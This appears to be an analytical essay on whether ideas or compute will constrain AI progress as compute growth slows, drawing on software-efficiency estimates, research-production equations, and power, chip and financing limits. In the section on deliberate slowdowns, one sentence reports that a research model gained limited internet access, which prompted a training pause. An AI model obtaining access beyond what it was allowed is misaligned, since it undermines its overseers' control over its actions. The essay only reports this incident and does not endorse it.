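# Whether ideas will limit AI progress as compute growth slows

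## What it means for compute or ideas to limit AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because developers use more computing power to build them and find better ways of using it, such as new model designs, new training methods, and cleaner or more useful data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to build the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year.

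Growth in computing power may slow later this decade if developers run into limits on electricity, money or chips. Over the same years, AI systems may take over much of AI research and make research ideas plentiful. People disagree about whether compute or ideas would then limit progress. The answer affects how much any one research contribution will matter, since a result matters less if it would have come soon anyway. Part of the disagreement is about words, because calling ideas "the bottleneck" can mean either of two things, and one can be true while the other is false.

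### Compute, software progress and effective compute

Compute is the work that chips do. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training compute is used to train a model that its developer intends to use or release. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before such a training run begins. Together they make up R&D compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), basic research and similar work, so not quite all of it was experiment compute in the strict sense. At two much smaller Chinese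 companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual FLOP than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, the logs of one project, the speech model Moshi, show a similar split in compute. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and final training less than 4%, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

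Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, due to better algorithms or data. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as the company's 2020 model GPT-3, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Based on comparisons like this, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI puts software progress at 2 to 5 times per year.

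Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. If a developer trains a new model with 5 times the compute of the last one and methods that are 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and 15 times the compute.

### Ideas, tested ideas and research labour

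Here, an idea is a proposed change to algorithms, data or training, and a tested idea is one that experiments have shown to work. The difference matters because proposing an idea can take almost no resources, while testing it takes most of them. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas become useful only at larger scale. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of training models to reason step by step, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important on later, larger ones. Researchers could not have learned either kind of result without running a large experiment.

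Research labour is the thinking and engineering that people or AI systems put into research, and coming up with ideas is only one part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps by which an improvement reaches one of the company's main models. Researchers design it, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge it into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI adds that compute also limits progress, and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

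The forecast that "ideas will be plentiful" is ambiguous because "ideas" could mean proposals or tested ideas. If an automated researcher (an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher) wrote ten thousand sensible proposals overnight, the stock of tested ideas would be the same the next morning. It would grow only as fast as someone could choose among the proposals, build the tests and find the chips to run them on.

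### How fast software progress is

Epoch AI's 2026 essay gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. The essay describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and presents the number as tentative. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5 times a year. The four estimates vary widely: 3.2 times a year from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science exam, 2.7 from the training of language models, 2.5 from image recognition, and 1.1 for the part of language-model progress that does not depend on how much compute a model uses.

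The first reason these estimates vary so much is that there is little data. Estimating software progress requires the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Public figures for training compute have become scarce since 2024, and the best models reach the top of benchmarks within a few years. With so few data points, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for twelve months, software would improve by a factor of 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million, in a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for models that had matched an earlier one with less compute. They found yearly gains of between 2 and 400 times, with a median near 10, and call the method quite unreliable.

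Statistical models smooth out this noise, but they rely on assumptions. A common one is that every developer has equally good software at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate in one such study by as much as a factor of nine.

Estimates also differ because they measure different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. That target is old and narrow. Estimates based on tasks that recent models can do tend to be higher, though sometimes not by much. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the length of software tasks that models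 can complete to estimate 3.5 times a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. There is no good public data on post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, complicates this further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a large efficiency gain if one leaves out the teacher's compute, as most estimates do.

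Finally, the algorithmic gain may depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a total gain of about 8 times in small runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for roughly a decade of progress. They trace much of the gap to a few improvements whose benefit grows with training compute.

"Several times a year" seems a fair reading of all this. Anything more exact depends heavily on what one chooses to count.

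### The standard model of idea production

Economists usually describe research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. It relates the speed of technological progress to the effort that goes into research and to the level that technology has already reached. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI, and the version with both compute and labour in it is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × (E^(1−a) × L^a)^k

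- A is software efficiency, the number by which one multiplies training compute to get effective compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises over time t, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to".
- E is experiment compute and L is research labour. The bracket combines them into one quantity, research effort.
- a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. One per cent more labour raises research effort by about a per cent, and one per cent more experiment compute raises it by about 1−a per cent.
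- k expresses how well research effort adds up. At k = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. Below 1, teams working side by side partly repeat one another's work.
- b, which is above zero, expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A makes the role of b easier to see. The percentage growth of software efficiency is then proportional to research effort to the power k, divided by A to the power b. The better the software already is, the more effort the next one per cent improvement takes. If b and k both equal 1, a laboratory whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep up the same percentage growth. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: deleting duplicate text from web data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

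Steady software progress therefore needs research effort that keeps growing. In the long run the equation settles at

growth of A = (k/b) × [(1−a) × growth of E + a × growth of L]

with all growth rates in logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues reckon that the adjustment takes only months while inputs are growing as fast as they are now. They quote a value for k/b of about 0.95 at OpenAI, which means that each doubling of research effort brings slightly less than a doubling of efficiency.

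Sources disagree about *a*, the weight of labour. Whitfill and colleagues give it as 0.67, which would make labour the more important input, but Tadepalli, drawing on the same underlying work, gives about two-thirds as the weight of compute. Tadepalli's version fits better with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of developing a model, so the calculations below use one-third for *a*.

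All of these parameters rest on weak evidence. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists the usual obstacles: too little good data, models that may be wrong, and measures of input and output that move together. The last is a particular problem in AI because staff and compute have both grown quickly at the same companies, so it is hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), an early attempt at estimation, used 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021. It concluded that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would rely on capital, here mostly compute, about five times as heavily as American science and engineering research does in general.

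### Complements and substitutes

The equation assumes that one per cent more labour always adds the same percentage to research effort, whatever the ratio of compute to labour. This may not be true in real laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue both sides of whether labour can replace compute. More labour might reduce the need for compute, because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better and learn more from small ones. But compute might still limit progress, because someone eventually has to test an idea in a large run, which more thinking can't replace.

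The elasticity of substitution, s, puts a number on this. Below 1 the inputs are complements: each is of little use without more of the other. Above 1 they are substitutes. At exactly 1 one gets the equation above. With equal weights on the two inputs, the general formula is

research effort = (½ E^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s−1)/s

A hypothetical laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and experiment compute, which together produce one unit of research effort. Automated researchers then multiply its labour, while its experiment compute stays the same.

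| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Going from ten times the labour to a hundred times adds almost nothing in the first row but multiplies the result by seven in the last. Two people could therefore agree about how good automated researchers will be and still disagree this much about what those researchers would achieve.

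### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call ideas the bottleneck sometimes mean that ideas account for most of the progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the natural way to divide up its growth is with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and software efficiency by a factor of 3, software supplies ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 5), or about 41%, of the growth. If compute growth slows to a factor of 1.5 and software progress stays the same, software's share rises to about 73%. The share rises only because compute is growing more slowly, and effective compute now grows by a factor of 4.5 each year instead of 15.

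Software's share of AI progress is uncertain because the rate of software progress is uncertain. If compute grows 5 times a year, software's share is 30% if efficiency doubles each year and 59% if it grows 10 times a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Tadepalli uses 46% for software's share of the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, with a range from 31% to 71%. He also cites two other methods that give 52% and 40%.

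It is a large assumption that software progress will hold as compute growth slows, because the standard model treats experiment compute as an input to software progress. Suppose k/b is 0.95, research staff doubles every year, and experiment compute grows at the same rate as training compute. If that rate falls from 5 to 1.5 times a year, software progress falls from about 3.5 times a year to 1.6. Software's share of total progress still rises from 43% to 54%, so ideas account for more of the progress even though useful ones arrive more slowly.

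People may also mean that ideas, or the labour that produces them, are the binding constraint, the input that would speed progress most if there were a little more of it. The shares above are not enough to establish this, because it depends on how scarce each input is relative to the other and on whether they are complements.

Suppose again that experiment compute and labour start out equal, and that labour doubles every year for three years. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if compute grows fivefold each year, chips become abundant and 1% more compute would raise research effort by only 0.06%. If compute grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, 1% more would raise effort by 0.7%, and compute becomes the binding constraint on research. With an elasticity of 2, extra compute is instead worth more after fast growth, when 1% more raises effort by 0.8%, than after slow growth, when it raises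 effort by 0.4%, because researchers can substitute labour for scarce compute.

If compute and research labour are complements, slower compute growth makes compute scarcer relative to researchers than it would otherwise have been, just as software's share of progress is rising. It could therefore be true both that ideas now matter more and that compute is now the bottleneck. How much compute limits progress depends on laboratories' starting mix of compute and researchers, which outsiders do not know, and on whether hiring slows too. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that hiring would slow, since the same investment pays for both. Unlike extra labour, extra compute can also go straight into a larger training run, which raises effective compute without any new ideas.

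A company's spending is one clue to which input limits its progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget to get the most from it, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which 1 per cent more of that input would raise research effort. A company that spends two-thirds of its budget on compute and the rest on labour is therefore acting as though 1 per cent more compute would raise research effort about twice as much as 1 per cent more labour. This split reflects its managers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

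Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking those managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The survey would be cheap, but the answers would need to be precise. In the equal-weights example, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 1.46 if it is 2. Few managers could tell those two apart from experience. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish the cases much better, but until recently no manager had reason to think about that question.

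## Whether compute growth will slow, and when

Compute growth might fall from 5 times a year to 1.5, as in the last examples. It will probably slow around the end of the decade, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that can't continue for long. How much it slows depends mostly on how much money AI companies can raise.

### How fast compute is growing

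*Trends in AI* (2026), an Epoch AI page last updated in November, still estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) grows fivefold a year. The other quantities in the table, also Epoch AI's estimates, have all grown more slowly.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
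| Computing power of all the chips OpenAI uses | 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3 times | since August 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world | 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.5 times | since 2023 |

The figure for training compute is the least up to date. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, from mid-2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The spending data are more recent. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company's compute spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling.

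Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while because a training run uses only part of its developer's chips, and the developer uses only part of the world's. Both shares can rise, but neither can pass 100%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% in May 2026 and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would double by late 2028 and reach about 80% by 2031. If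 four or five developers grew at that pace, their combined share would reach 100% sooner, and after that their combined compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest to reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times. Developers could make up the difference only by using more chips at once.

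### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, its estimate of the rate at the time, until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow, and concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
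|---|---|---|
| Power, using data centres in several regions | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100s or equivalent | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays as signals pass through the chips | not applicable | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI uses the H100, an Nvidia chip, as its unit of computing power. The study's forecast was that electricity would run short first, then chips.

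So far, AI compute and power capacity have grown at least as fast as forecast. The forecast of 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030, with growth of 4 times a year, implies between 1×10^26 and 4×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, so Grok 4 was slightly early. The study's central estimate was that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had reached 30 gigawatts by the last quarter of 2025. Most data-centre capacity is in the United States, so the country was probably more than halfway to the 2030 figure after two years.

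Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, which was the study's low estimate for what a single training run might use in 2030. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the total sold will pass 100 million during 2027.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The study covered only what was technically possible, not whether anyone would pay for it, and the early years were always going to be the easiest. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would still be 400 times as large as Grok 4's.

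### Power

Problems with electricity supply are already delaying data centres. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Buyers now wait four or five years for transformers, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom, and one utility, AEP Ohio, has stopped connecting new data centres. Anthropic has estimated that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

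The power shortage is mainly a shortage of grid connections. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it to data centers. A developer willing to pay can avoid some of the wait for a connection by building its own supply. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that a company could arrange a rapid expansion using gas or solar within three to five years. Since chips are expensive, few companies would leave them idle to save on a gas turbine. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

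The largest sites have kept growing despite the delays. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. The record for computing power doubles every seven months, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Power therefore seems to delay individual sites and raise their cost, at least until about 2028. It could become a firmer limit if waits for transformers and grid connections keep getting longer.

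### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory, and a packaging step that joins the two. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited production in 2025. It had identified the same two constraints in a 2024 study. Manufacturers can relieve these constraints faster than they can build a new chip factory, and output is still rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

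Processor supply could limit compute growth later. In a comment on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader estimated that AI used only 5 to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. AI companies could therefore get more of this capacity by outbidding makers of phones and other products. The reader broke the growth of training compute, about 3.3 times a year, into three factors that multiply together: computing power per unit of chip area (1.35 times a year), the area of AI chips produced (1.65 times) and the share of those chips used in one training run (1.5 times).

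Two of the three parts can't last, because the share of chips in one run has a ceiling and the area produced will depend on new factories once AI has taken the spare capacity. The reader guessed that longer-term growth would be about 1.56 times a year if investment also slows. Another reader expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028. Both are informal estimates from 2025, and sales since then have probably used up some of the spare capacity they describe.

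### Construction time

Larger projects take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this alone would slow compute growth, and estimated the delay at each level of investment by a single AI company.

| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
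| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Long building times matter more if investors pay in stages, and the argument is that they will, because nobody knows what the returns will be. They would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute, wait to see what it earns, and then decide about the next one. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer waits, the date moves to about 2035.

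The essay's own objections are good ones. Investors may learn to judge returns before a project is finished, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Spending has also sped up since, so investors evidently paid for new data centres without waiting to see returns from the last round. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025.

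Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the list of planned sites reflects this. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2, the current record holder in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites should then return the record size to its earlier trend by early 2028. Training runs could still grow in the meantime if developers link several sites for one run, though this is uncommon and has so far been shown to work only for smaller runs.

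### Money

Nesov estimates the cost of continuing the trend. The systems that trained the leading models of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. The site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI is using from 2026 was to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips and cost $22 billion to $28 billion, which means costs grew by a factor of about 2.35 a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers just about plausible. In 2030 it would cost $770 billion, and Nesov doubts anyone would pay that unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

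Nesov has also given rounder figures of $150 billion and $900 billion. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which in that version is 2.2 times every two years, or nearly 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI's latest measurement of this rate is almost the same. Nesov's essay uses a slightly lower rate of 1.4 times a year, compared with 3.55 times a year for training systems up to 2026. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years at 1.4 times a year, or 19 years at Epoch AI's rate.

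The assumed starting cost may be too low. Works in Progress expects the Abilene project to cost well over $40 billion. At the same growth rate from that starting point, a system would cost more than $200 billion in 2028. But much of the price of a data centre is profit for Nvidia. A comment on Nesov's essay suggests that competition could cut costs by 30 to 60%, which would be a one-time saving and wouldn't change the growth rate afterwards.

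Nesov's forecast depends on what lenders will accept, and a building plan by Anthropic has since tested that. Anthropic announced the $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

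Most of the money, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the loans. Broadcom has agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such backing and is repaid last. It carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the backed debt. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

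Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for 2026 and 2027. The evidence is weaker for 2029, because the deals rely heavily on the credit of Broadcom and Google, which can't guarantee every deal. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the same debt per gigawatt as the existing deals, including the buildings, that would require about $900 billion in debt.

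The largest owners of data centres are running short of spare cash too. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have raised their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown 23%, according to Epoch AI's figures in The Next Web (2026). Spending was on course to overtake that cash in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. According to FactSet (2026), all five companies are increasingly turning to debt, new shares and leases.

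Analysts expect this spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027, and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. If they are right, Nesov's slowdown begins in 2028. But the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion this January to $730 billion in July, so it would be unwise to rely on a forecast for 2029.

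The opposite forecast also has problems. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken most of the world's chips, keeping their compute growing fourfold each year would require capital expenditure to more than double annually, even with chips getting cheaper. Using Epoch AI's latest figure for chip prices, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to about $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion in 2029. Nobody could finance this unless AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster.

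### Markets and voters

Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026).

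The fall came after the Anthropic deals, so those deals can't show how lenders will behave now. Money that lenders have already committed will pay for chips through 2027. Lenders pay out the loans for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, as the equipment arrives. A lasting fall in confidence would therefore first affect new projects and the compute available from 2028 onwards.

Local opposition takes effect after a similar delay. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on 3 November, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). A large site that loses its approval now would have opened in about late 2028. Developers can look for places with less opposition, but a site with power, permits and a grid connection is hard to replace, and each refusal makes the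 remaining sites more valuable.

### Slowdowns by choice

Developers can also slow down deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) explained that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

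Pauses this short make little difference. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and chips that the training run would have used are available for other work, including experiments.

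Limits on all R&D compute would restrict experiments as well as final training. One current proposal, from Amodei, would give the government the power to block risky training and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development altogether. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None of these proposals is law. If Congress passed one in 2027, it could slow compute growth more than any of the physical limits would by then.

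### What slower growth leaves for experiments

If spending on chips levelled off, the world's total compute would grow more slowly, but it would stop growing only if companies almost stopped buying chips. Suppose chip sales have been growing 2.5 times a year, and spending then stays flat while chips keep getting cheaper at Epoch AI's rate. Ignoring old chips that wear out, total compute would grow about 1.9 times in the first year, 1.7 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third. If spending instead fell by half, total compute would still grow about 1.45 times in the first year.

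Training runs would also keep getting larger, but would take longer to reach a given size. If training compute grows 5 times a year from Grok 4, it will reach the 2×10^29 FLOP of the 2024 forecast in early 2029. At 2.5 times a year, it will reach that level around the start of 2032, and at 1.5 times a year, in 2040.

Compute for experiments may grow at a different rate than the world's total compute or the compute used in the largest training runs, because developers also need chips for inference (running finished models for customers). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share the year before. OpenAI's R&D compute therefore grew more slowly than its total compute, which rose fourfold.

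Final training runs compete with experiments for R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that they took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If a company started from that division, doubled its R&D compute every year, and made its final training runs fivefold larger each year, those runs would take up all of its R&D compute in about two and a half years.

| Year | R&D compute | Final training | Left for experiments and other research |
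|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,250 | impossible |

Training compute continues on trend for two years, while research compute stops growing in the second. In its essay on construction times, Epoch AI similarly expected training compute to keep growing 5 times a year for another one or two years after total compute slowed. Researchers could therefore run short of compute, and perhaps find fewer improvements, before growth in training runs slowed. A company could instead protect its experiments by letting training runs grow more slowly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened, since developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training or research.

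### The range of dates

Most estimates put the slowdown between 2027 and 2030. The earliest cause is that training runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Nesov expects money to run short between 2027 and 2029, and analysts expect spending to level off from 2028. Even if money stays available, the leading developers would run out of chips to rent from others between about 2028 and 2031.

Compute growth seems likely to slow from 5x a year to 2.5x or 3x by around 2030, since this would happen even if chip supply kept growing at its present rate. It is less certain to slow to 1.5x, because that would require total spending to stop growing.

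Revenue could affect these dates more than any other factor. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. If AI companies keep growing at close to that rate, lenders will have good reason to finance the $140 billion training systems of 2028, and perhaps larger ones. Robots or AI systems that shortened construction would also delay the slowdown. Disappointing revenue, more expensive credit, longer waits for grid connections, or a law that limits training would make it come sooner.

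A slowdown in compute growth should show up first in chip sales. New chips take roughly a quarter to come into use and a large training run may last nine months, so a fall in sales would affect finished models about a year later. The effect on AI progress could take longer to appear. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

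## The view that slower compute growth makes ideas matter more

If compute growth slows, more of the progress in AI may have to come from better ideas. In 2022 the argument for this view was that nobody could keep paying for ever-larger training runs. By late 2025 its best-known supporter was arguing instead that more compute, even if affordable, would no longer produce the most important improvements.

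### An early forecast

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extrapolated OpenAI's 2018 finding that compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11-fold a year. If that trend had continued and compute prices had stayed constant, the largest run would have cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of chips halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027.

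Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already, and that progress would then depend more on better algorithms and on applications. They advised governments to attract and train researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on compute.

The trend did break. Growth in training compute fell to about fivefold a year, and Grok 4 used roughly 1/900 of the compute that the old trend implied for mid-2025. But Lohn and Musser were wrong about much of what would follow. They thought the main obstacle to larger models was arguably moving data between chips, and noted that some experts doubted developers could split training across many more of them. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest models at the time, had trained on 4,480 chips, while the leading systems had about 100,000 by 2024.

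They also expected developers to move from giant models to specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took only a few weeks to train on 16 chips. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and probably took 60 to 150 times as much compute as GPT-3, according to Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*. At the end of that year, CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* still described demand for the largest models as slowing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and now spends more than 20 times as much in a single quarter.

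Compute growth has already slowed once, from 11-fold to fivefold a year, and companies became keener on compute afterwards. Fivefold growth was still enough to make scaling worthwhile, and 2.5-fold or threefold growth might be too.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling began when researchers found that putting more data and compute into pretraining dependably improved the model. Companies liked this approach because it was a low-risk way to invest, much safer than paying researchers to come up with something new.

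Sutskever thinks scaling up pretraining is becoming less effective. Pretraining data is finite, and compute is already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do. He concludes that the field is returning to research, "just with big computers."

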